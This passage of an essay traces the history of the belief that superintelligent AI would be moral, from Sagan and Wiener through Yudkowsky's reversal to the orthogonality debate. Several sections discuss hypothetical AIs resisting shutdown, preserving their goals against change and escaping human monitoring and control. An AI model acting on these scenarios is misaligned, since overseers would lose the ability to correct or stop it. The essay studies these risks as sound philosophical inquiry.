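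A belief that began as projection can still be true, and Sagan's fear of nuclear war may have led him to notice a real danger that any technological civilization would face. Charbonneau herself credits SETI with encouraging scientists to cooperate across the Iron Curtain and to campaign against nuclear weapons. Why people first held a belief matters less when they can test it, but nobody can yet test whether advanced extraterrestrials are peaceful. The figures in the worked example are invented because no real ones exist.

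### "Technological adolescence" and AI

Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" compares a civilization to a teenager who has become strong before becoming sensible. Nobody knows how many civilizations reach maturity, but the comparison makes survival sound likely because most teenagers grow up. Unlike most teenagers, a civilization has no parents to supervise it.

The phrase has since appeared in writing about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, titled a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI *The Adolescence of Technology*. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask extraterrestrials how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. In Amodei's essay, as in Sagan's writing, the adolescent is humanity. The phrase expresses hope that people will learn to control a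 dangerous technology, and does not imply that the technology will become good as it becomes more intelligent.

SETI scientists had worried about AI long before this. Charbonneau quotes Shklovskii warning in 1965 that "the creation of artificial intelligent beings" might cause a crisis fatal to a civilization. His warning raises a further problem for the survival argument, because a civilization destroyed by its own machines, unlike one that destroys itself in a nuclear war, may leave behind something that can send messages. The machines could last for millions of years without ever fighting one another, and we might take their radio signals as proof that their makers had survived.

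## The belief among early advocates of superintelligence

Shklovskii feared that intelligent machines might destroy the civilizations that built them. Many of the people who most wanted to build such machines expected them to be good, for reasons that often resemble Condorcet's or Teilhard's. This resemblance doesn't prove influence, and better evidence comes from what these writers cited and read, and from what they later said had persuaded them. Some borrowed directly from older ideas about cosmic evolution. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who left the fullest account among them of his reasoning, traced his belief mainly to arguments with his parents.

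### Wiener and Good on machine purposes

Some of the first scientists to write about highly intelligent machines did not share the belief. One was Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. Wiener warned that a learning machine might pursue its goal in ways its makers had not foreseen, and too fast for them to stop it. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw," in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener thought a machine that learned to fight wars by playing a war game might likewise win on points at the cost of national survival.

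Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and completely obedient. He remarked that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out human intentions. His reply does not answer Wiener's warning, because the father in the story got exactly what he asked for.

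I. J. Good was hopeful about machines that could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that after the first such machine people would never need to invent anything else, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good did not claim that intelligence would make the machine docile, and people could get these instructions only from a machine that was already docile. He began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction."

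Good influenced later writers. Yudkowsky credits him with the term "intelligence explosion." Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted Good's remark about docility in a 1993 paper, reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and asked whether people could guide events so that they would survive. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

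### Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed machines that would replace us. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. They would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes as we, like aged parents, "silently fade away." He thought little need be lost, because the robots would benefit from remembering almost everything about us.

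Moravec valued the robots for what they could become, whether or not they would be kind to us. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's later essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes Moravec, without giving a source, as calling it "absurdly anthropocentric" to propose that vastly superior machines should keep humans in luxury. His willingness to see humans replaced resembles Tsiolkovsky's, but he credited a different source, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith had suggested that life began as clay crystals, which organic molecules later displaced, and Moravec thought machines would displace us in the same way. The theory is not morally reassuring, because the clay gained nothing from being displaced.

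In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves toward more complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty and creativity, and toward "greater levels of subtle attributes such as love." Because religions describe God as having these qualities without limit, he concluded that evolution moves toward God but never arrives. Teilhard had said something very similar, but when Kurzweil describes his early influences, he instead recalls a Unitarian church that taught him about many religions, and adventure novels in which the young inventor Tom Swift Jr. always found an idea that saved the day.

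Kurzweil supports his claims about computing with many graphs of speed and cost, but he has no comparable measurements of love. When he discusses hostile AI, he argues that no technical safeguard can hold back a greater intelligence for long, and that the best protection is to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge today, so that the AI our society produces will share those values. Promoting them would matter much less if evolution reliably led to love.

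Teilhard certainly influenced the American physicist Frank Tipler. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler used Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for a final state of the universe with unlimited computing power. He expected the minds of that time to love us enough to bring everyone who had ever lived back to life in a simulation. His theory required the universe to collapse eventually, but in 1998 astronomers reported that its expansion is speeding up.

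### The Extropians and Goertzel's Cosmism

The Extropians were a small movement, centred in California, that wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and in the 1990s their e-mail list became one of the main forums for debating superintelligence. More's *Extropian Principles* called for continual ethical, intellectual and physical self-improvement. He presented ethical improvement as something for people to work at, and did not claim that it follows from intellectual improvement.

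More has written that Nietzsche directly influenced him. Nietzsche despised pity, so his influence gives no reason to expect higher minds to be benevolent. The Extropians also disagreed about how quickly AI would advance. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) quotes More as having no doubt that AI would reach the human level, but doubting that it would then jump straight to superintelligence.

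The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took the name of his philosophy from the Russian Cosmists, including Tsiolkovsky, and set it out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). The book's list of convictions, written mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco, includes predictions that people will merge with technology and spread to the stars, and that new ethical systems will arise, based partly on spreading joy, growth and freedom through the universe.

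Goertzel did not adopt all of Tsiolkovsky's philosophy. His own basic values are joy, growth and choice, and a serious commitment to choice would rule out replacing imperfect creatures without asking them, as Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings do. But such a commitment protects humans only if the superior minds share it. In a 2010 blog post, Goertzel argued that they might. He objected to treating a future AI as a random pick from all possible minds, since people would design and teach it. His argument is a reason to expect some human influence on the AI's values, but it depends on the AI's upbringing more than on its intelligence.

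### Why Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to be moral

Yudkowsky is now best known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced a web page called *Staring Into The Singularity* to the Extropians mailing list. He included an "Interim Meaning of Life," which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, after which he thought the future would be beyond human understanding. Within weeks, according to a message he forwarded to the list, a correspondent objected that he was treating important open questions as closed.

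Eliezer Yudkowsky explained where his belief came from in a series of essays in 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that his parents kept telling him experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, especially when he questioned their religion. He concluded that people who said such things did not understand intelligence. When someone later told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were making the same mistake. He reasoned that he had built his own code of ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality."

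The chimpanzee example shows at most that some kinds of moral thinking require intelligence. Terman had made a similar mistake about foresight. In a 2004 message to another mailing list, Yudkowsky still rejected the claim that intelligence and morality are unrelated in humans, but he thought that years of arguing against it had made him prone to the opposite mistake about AI. He had treated a tendency that may be real in social beings as a law for every possible mind.

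None of the philosophers in the earlier history appears in this account. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky names two other influences. One was *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a book by the journalist Ed Regis about scientists with extravagant plans, including Moravec. The other was a passage by Vinge about the Singularity. When he read it, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. Both writers helped persuade him that superintelligence was coming, but he does not say that either convinced him it would be moral. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote, as Moravec might have, that the role of humanity, as of every technological species, is "to become or create our successors."

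### Why the case in which nothing matters cancels out

By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted a proof that building a superintelligence was right. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), where he warned that he did not fully trust his memory of it. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Either some outcomes are better than others, or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, no choice is better or worse than any other, so this possibility cannot count against any plan.
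3. We can therefore plan as if some outcomes are better, even without knowing which.
4. Humans have argued about this for thousands of years without settling it, so the problem is probably too hard for them, but a superintelligence could solve it.
5. Once it knew what was right, it would do it.
6. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

He thought this also answered the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He reasoned that if killing everyone was right, he had no grounds for objecting, and that if nothing was right, building the machine was not wrong either.

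Messages from the time confirm much of this. In a February 1999 message to the Extropians, Yudkowsky considered an AI that starts with no goals. Let *p* be the unknown probability that some goal has a value other than zero, and let *V(A)* be the value of an action *A* if so. The expected value of *A* is then

*p* × *V(A)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V(A)*.

The factor *p* is the same for every action, so as long as it is above zero, it doesn't affect which action comes out best. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI could always act as if something matters. He also expected the AI to form its own goals by reasoning, whatever goals its programmers had given it.

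The cancellation is sound, and Yudkowsky later noticed that it works even if "nothing matters" does not mean a value of zero. If every outcome were worth 100, that possibility would also cancel out. The argument fails at the fifth step, which leaves out the possibility that something matters and the superintelligence does not act on it. Invented figures can show how much difference this omission makes, if not building the superintelligence counts as zero.

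| What is true | Value of building | Chance in Yudkowsky's argument | Chance with the missing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Something matters, and the superintelligence follows it | +100 | 50% | 25% |
| Something matters, and the superintelligence ignores it | −200 | 0% | 25% |
| **Expected value of building** | | **+50** | **−25** |

Raising the chance that nothing matters to 90 percent, and splitting the rest equally, would bring the −25 closer to zero but leave it negative. With these values, building is worthwhile only if a superintelligence would follow what matters at least two times out of three. The argument includes no estimate of how likely that is.

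Yudkowsky left this possibility out because he took "should" to mean whatever compels a mind to act, so any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. This is the extreme view that Mackie attributed to Plato. Yudkowsky also assumed that whatever compelled all minds would be what humans mean by "right," and he later recognized that he had never argued for this. Even if some reasoning did compel all minds to act, it might compel them to do something terrible.

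Yudkowsky had already considered something close to the missing case in 1998. *Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave our world alone or have limited dealings with it. The last is that they might end up with "essentially arbitrary goals," perhaps ones humans had programmed into them. Yudkowsky called this totally improbable and warned people not to attempt it. He argued that truths are more stable than lies as a mind grows more intelligent, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth." He therefore expected goals that programmers simply imposed to fade as the AI redesigned itself, while goals with reasons behind them would survive.

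If moral realism is true, a superintelligence might well keep its true moral beliefs and lose its false ones. But a goal, like a taste for chocolate, is not a mistaken belief that further learning would correct, although Yudkowsky himself used chocolate as an example of a taste that would not last.

### "Spare atoms" and the debate with Bostrom

By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers," his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms." He accepted this possibility and asked whether it would be so terrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. Like Tsiolkovsky, he kept the first three steps of the belief and doubted the fourth, but his Powers might kill us for efficiency rather than out of compassion.

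He said our prospects depended on three questions: whether superintelligences would still need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, we would die. He said he found excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and that the arguments changed every month.

In 1999, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed giving AIs fundamental values that included respect for human rights, as a precaution. If there was an objective morality, he argued, superintelligences should discover it and change their values anyway, so the precaution would do no harm. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept this as a rational outcome of the debate, but would rather explain a goal's benefits to an AI than impose the goal. He worried that an AI might go insane if its original goals conflicted with those it had worked out for itself.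 In another message, he predicted that imposed goals would not last, so people would have to keep shutting the AIs down.

Bostrom answered that people do not change their fundamental values by reasoning. Yudkowsky said they do so whenever they change religion. But a convert may change churches because of a deeper wish to find the truth or be saved, and that wish stays the same. In any case, Bostrom's precaution would do little harm if Yudkowsky was right that superintelligences would find moral truth by themselves, and it might save everyone if he was wrong.

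### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found in July 2000, began as an effort to bring about superintelligence. Its creation made much of his earlier *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls noticing a small problem in 2000: even if life is meaningless, some people might prefer an AI that did not kill them. He already had an answer, which was that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences is not right either. But those people would still have a reason to oppose his project, and they might include Brian Atkins, who was funding it.

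Yudkowsky therefore began working out a backup morality for the AI, in case superintelligences did not find motives by pure reasoning, though he still thought his original view was correct. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he describes admitting a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, while still wanting to start programming as soon as he had the money. He later regretted retreating so gradually, because each small change of opinion let him repair his plan and continue.

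The backup became the subject of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a nearly book-length study of how to design a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them, whether or not it has anything like human friendship. He ruled out designs that work only if the AI stays limited or believes something false, since these would fail once it became more intelligent. He also addressed the common fear that an AI would be selfish, arguing that selfishness is a product of evolution and that an AI need not have it. By the same reasoning, an AI need not have sympathy either.

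*Creating Friendly AI* keeps a little of Yudkowsky's earlier optimism. He hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that meant. To show how facts can settle a moral dispute, he imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, so an AI could resolve the dispute by finding out which side is safer. Condorcet would have approved of the example, but it works only because everyone involved already values human life. An AI that didn't could use the same accident figures to kill more people.

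Yudkowsky dates the collapse of his old view to late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recounts writing a science-fiction story about a mindless physical effect that forced particular outcomes. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw all three as "optimization processes," which push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He then thought of an AI as having a model, which predicts each action's results, and a utility function, which ranks them. A better model helps the AI reach whatever ranks highest, and the ranking could be anything.

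A defender of the belief can reply that real minds may not divide so neatly, and that people sometimes change what they want when they learn more. Still, Yudkowsky had found a clear description of an agent that could grow more intelligent without becoming better, and nothing in his earlier argument ruled out a superintelligence of this kind. He also realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the space it could reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine that is always preparing to serve a value it has not yet found has good reason to gather resources, and perhaps no reason to stop.

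### What the reversal did to his research

Until 2000, Yudkowsky wanted any superintelligence as soon as possible, by whatever method seemed likely to work. He had favoured an open-source "Manhattan Project" to try many approaches at once. After late 2002 he thought that nobody should go ahead without knowing that a design was safe, and that he was not ready to write code. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says that until then he had never really believed the project could fail and kill everyone.

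Part of his earlier case for haste was that advanced weapons might destroy humanity before a superintelligence arrived. Suppose, continuing with the invented figures, that not building leads to a disaster worth −100 if anything matters, so that its expected value is −50. Building at once, at −25, is then better. A third option is to delay building and do research to make the superintelligence safer. If that research raised the chance that it would follow what matters from 50 to 90 percent, waiting would be better than building at once unless the chance of disaster during the delay was above about 70 percent.

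In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster," and were more the people we wished to be, wherever different people's wishes agree. He thought choosing a goal was easier than making an AI keep one without wiping out humanity. An AI that learned to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Wiener had made much the same point with the story of the monkey's paw.

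He illustrated this with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would recognize that Fred really wants box B. Fred also wants to kill Steve, and says this is because Steve hurts other people. His real motive is hatred, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he became more like the person he wants to be, he would be horrified by his plan.

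Some of the old belief survives here in a more modest form. Yudkowsky still expected knowledge and reflection to improve what people want, but the improvement now began with human wishes, including the wish to be better. If Fred learned and thought as much as he could and was still glad that he hated Steve, working out Fred's deeper wishes would not save Steve. Yudkowsky relied partly on other people's disagreement to prevent such harm, and wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If human wishes proved too confused to combine, the AI was to stop safely instead of guessing. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a good superintelligence that set better rules for the world and then faded into the background, but he thought he had no right to program this preference into it.

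Other researchers criticized the decision to put safety first. In the discussion below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious group was unlikely to build one first. Yudkowsky replied that safety determines which designs are acceptable, so it cannot be added to a finished machine.

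Legg was right about the race. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has not built a powerful AI, while DeepMind and its competitors have. They did it largely by training systems on enormous amounts of data, without first working out the complete theory Yudkowsky wanted. Their success does not show whether their methods can make a superintelligence safe.

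## Whether a superintelligence would find and follow moral truth

Yudkowsky gave up the idea that any superintelligence would be moral, but some philosophers still take it seriously. The best argument for it combines moral realism with a very strong form of moral internalism:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover these truths.
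3. Any being that recognizes a moral truth is moved to act on it, strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. A superintelligence would therefore do what is right.

This argument would apply equally to a machine, an octopus or an extraterrestrial because, unlike Condorcet's and Spencer's, it does not rely on sympathy, schooling or a need for good neighbours. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order." He doubts that they are all true. If they were, he says, the universe would be remarkably benign, because its laws would both allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that sufficiently intelligent matter works for the good.

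### Whether intelligence would find moral truths

One defence of the second premise compares moral truths with mathematical ones. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all reach the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them.

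But a mathematician can check each step of a proof, whereas moral philosophers often test a principle against cases they already feel sure about. They reject a rule that would let a surgeon kill one patient to save five others with his organs, because they are surer that the killing is wrong than that the rule is right. An intelligent descendant of Darwin's hive-bees could use the same method but feel sure about different cases. Greater intelligence would help both humans and bees remove contradictions from their beliefs, but they might still disagree. A realist can answer that some moral truths, such as that agony is bad, are evident to anyone who understands them, in which case it matters less which cases each side felt sure about at first.

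According to Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to notice what matters ethically and learning to notice what matters as evidence may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral, only that the two kinds of learning may normally go together.

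Dung's plain-language summary of his paper, also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024), gives a historical example that seems to support such a connection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most of the outstanding ones left Germany and Austria. But many left because they or their spouses were Jewish and the government had dismissed them. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, stayed and campaigned against "Jewish physics."

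Even so, the second premise is plausible if the first is true. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. He added that its designers would still have to choose its original motivations. The main dispute is therefore about the third premise, that moral knowledge would change what a superintelligence wants.

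### What the orthogonality thesis says

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the usual statement of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ..." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want only for what it buys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

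The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not imply that a superintelligence would probably have a bad goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who think AI is dangerous often establish the claim about possibility and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

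Bostrom says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, is not only possible but would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This was a reasonable guess in 2012. It is less obvious now, because the most capable systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and pick up detailed knowledge of human values, though that knowledge doesn't guarantee that they share those values.

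If the orthogonality thesis is true, it refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being must be good. To estimate how dangerous a superintelligence would be, people also need to know which goals its makers are likely to give it, on purpose or by accident.

### Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments

Bostrom's main argument is that the same skill at planning can serve any goal. The kind of agent that changed Yudkowsky's mind, with a model and a separate utility function, illustrates this. It chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

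EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over every possible outcome *o*,

where P is the probability of an outcome given the action and U is how much the agent values that outcome. Learning that people would condemn an action improves the agent's estimates of P, but nothing in the formula makes this knowledge change U.

Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A highly intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, it might never acquire them, or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires.

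Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday the man might book an operation without anaesthetic for the next day to save a few pounds, knowing he will regret it when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that such a man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a superintelligence might lack some faculty needed for full rationality or for a complete grasp of moral facts, and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

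*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, many combinations of goals and intelligence are impossible. Bostrom's answer preserves the orthogonality thesis by separating moral understanding from intelligence, but this fits awkwardly with his definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind to surpass humans in practically every field. A machine that surpassed us in everything except ethics might not fully meet that definition, but it would be no less dangerous.

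Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, defends a narrower thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He admits that the original is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that does not refer to their intelligence and is not too complicated to use.

The first concerns agents that could exist in principle. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works with any utility function. It could not run on any real computer, but Armstrong imagines a similar agent with a particular goal designing the best AI that could exist in our world to pursue that goal. Anyone who denies that an efficient AI with that goal is possible must hold that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with a million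 years, vast resources and a strong wish to succeed.

The second stage concerns AI at the human level. Humans have had an enormous variety of goals, and Armstrong thinks it reasonable to assume that an AI could have any of them. People also pursue many more things as means than as ends. Many would do almost anything if threatened with death, and would do it carefully and intelligently. Similarly, an AI could contain an intelligent part that wants to survive and a simpler part that threatens to erase it unless it makes progress toward some arbitrary goal. The AI as a whole would then pursue that goal.

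In the third stage, Armstrong considers whether all superintelligences that humans could build would end up with similar goals. He finds it plausible that some goals would be out of reach, but not that nearly all attempts to build a superintelligence would lead to the same few goals. Someone with immoral aims would try hard to stop an AI from becoming moral, and for the goals to converge, every such attempt would have to fail. He also asks why failures should lead AIs toward one morality, when accidents and programming mistakes might equally give them many different goals.

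The first stage is the most convincing. AIXI is defined so that no moral discovery could change its goal, so a defender of the belief has to say that such an agent would not be truly intelligent. That would only be a dispute about the word "intelligent", since the agent would still plan better than we do. The later stages are less certain, because the only methods people can use to build a superintelligence might also give it some human values.

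### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make an AI treat people well. They conclude that people can't rely on any of them without deliberately designing for it.

An AI might treat people well because it benefits from doing so. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) summarizes Fox's objection that such benevolence depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward the AI. People may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. Similarly, a dishonest baker has a reason to behave while an inspector can close his shop, but he would lose that reason if he owned all the flour and employed the inspector.

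An AI might instead acquire a lasting benevolent disposition so that others would trust it. Bostrom explains that an AI that wanted to make a deal could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partner check that it had done so. It would then keep its word even after the partner lost all power over it. But this requires a partner who can read the AI's goals and has something the AI wants, and a promise protects people only from what the AI has promised not to do.

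Finally, an AI might come to value human welfare for its own sake. This sometimes happens to people, as when a man takes up charity work to impress his neighbours and ends up caring about the families he helps. Fox and Shulman think this is unlikely in a powerful AI, because changing its final goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

The AI researcher Mark Waser replied to Fox and Shulman in a 2011 paper, *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*. He argued that they reached their conclusion by treating an AI's goals as imposed from outside, in which case an AI given an evil goal obviously won't be benevolent. He defined wisdom as choosing the goal of fulfilling as many goals as possible, including those of others, and argued that a wise agent becomes more benevolent as its intelligence grows. He also thought cooperation helps with almost any goal, so an AI will tend toward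 benevolence unless something counteracts that tendency.

Waser's first argument works only because his definition of wisdom already includes concern for other agents' goals. The paperclip maximizer is not wise in this sense, and its intelligence would not make it so. His second argument is stronger when agents have roughly equal power. Two traders who may meet again have good reason to be fair to each other, but a superintelligence that could take whatever it wanted would have much less reason to trade.

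### Whether an agent would revise its goals

Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. People imagine a mind like ours but more capable when they say that superintelligence would escape our control, but they mean only skill at finding means to a given end when they say that intelligence can serve any goal. Humans can also question whether an end is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

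Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, it works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To get that far, it has to think about much more than the board. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that its thinking would then stop short of the idea that some things are more important than winning at Go.

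They also connect the dispute to the disagreement between Kant and Hume, which the philosopher David Chalmers discussed in *The Singularity* (2010). On Hume's view, a being can have any values, however rational it is. Kant's view implies that some values are more rational than others, so an extremely rational being should have good ones. Chalmers noted that if Kant was right that rational beings must value one another, we might expect superintelligences to value us, at least if we count as rational.

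One reason to side with Kant is consistency. If I think others should respect my goals because I am a rational being, then I should respect the goals of other rational beings. But a superintelligence could pursue its goals without thinking that anyone should respect them, as a fox takes a hen without claiming a right to it. Kant could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a fox, would act for reasons, but acting for reasons does not obviously require making claims on others.

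Häggström and Dung both accept that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but argue that it would rarely have a reason to change them. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its only current standard is the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would produce a trillion paperclips and changing it would produce none, the AI will keep its goal. Dung compares this to a player who wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so the change would be a mistake judged by his present goal.

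This account offers an explanation for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The idea that being turned off would prevent a win is useful to a program whose goal is to win at Go. The program can also consider the idea that some things are more important than Go, but Häggström argues that this idea is false if "important" means whatever serves the program's own goal. A more intelligent agent is better at rejecting falsehoods, so greater intelligence might make the program less likely to accept the idea.

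Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switched its goal to preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first AI would then change its goal without any moral insight, because switching would result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent AI could not look beyond its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal would always have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal that moral truth cannot change. If the Tall Order holds, no sufficiently intelligent mind can have such a goal.

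Müller and Cannon can also point out that people revise goals that seem basic to them, such as serving God or their country. Dung replies that humans may have deeper drives, such as those for food and air, that they do not revise. Dung adds that humans may differ from AIs, whose goals can come from a separate process that their reasoning does not affect.

The second reply is more convincing, but it depends on how people build the AI. An AI with many vague and conflicting aims might revise them as people do, but how it revised them would depend on what else it cared about. A soldier who deserts after seeing his army burn a village already cared about more than victory, while one who cared only about victory might just learn how quickly thatch burns. Müller and Cannon therefore show that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, but not that it would end up with better ones.

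### Pearce and Adelstein on knowing what matters

The philosopher David Pearce argues that an agent that understood everything relevant could not be indifferent to others. His *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an excerpt from his longer essay *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a godlike ability to take other perspectives. In the longer essay, he compares this ability to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. A mind that felt everyone's pain this way would have the same reason to avoid hurting others as we have to keep our hands out of a fire.

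This would be a strong motive, but the argument then applies only to minds that feel. By Pearce's definition, a machine that felt nothing would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence, but it might still predict human behaviour perfectly, and it could still defeat us. Even a mind that shared our pain could stop the pain by curing us, cutting the connection or painlessly killing us, so it would have to care about more than relief to choose the cure.

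Pearce does not expect this benevolence to favour humans. He says a godlike intelligence could no more be specially friendly to humans than to "Aryans," and he doubts it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to remain in our present form. The benevolent intelligence he describes might therefore treat us much as Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings treat imperfect life, or might improve us without asking.

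The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein gave a simpler argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* (2023). He said that Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays would start to care if he were fully rational, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, he argued, a mind millions of times more intelligent than any human should see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Objections left Adelstein at close to 50 percent on whether the thesis is true, and he remained worried about AI.

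Bostrom would reply that an agent can be excellent at planning without being rational in this fuller sense. Adelstein therefore needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would be both. The best reason may be that a mind able to tell good evidence from bad in every science has to be sensitive to reasons of some kind, and might notice reasons for action as well. But training and competition would correct an agent that ignores evidence much more reliably than one that ignores the badness of other people's pain. Ignoring evidence soon leads to mistakes that hinder an agent's plans, while ignoring the badness of others' pain may never make it fail at anything it is trying to do.

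### What remains if only one of the two positions is true

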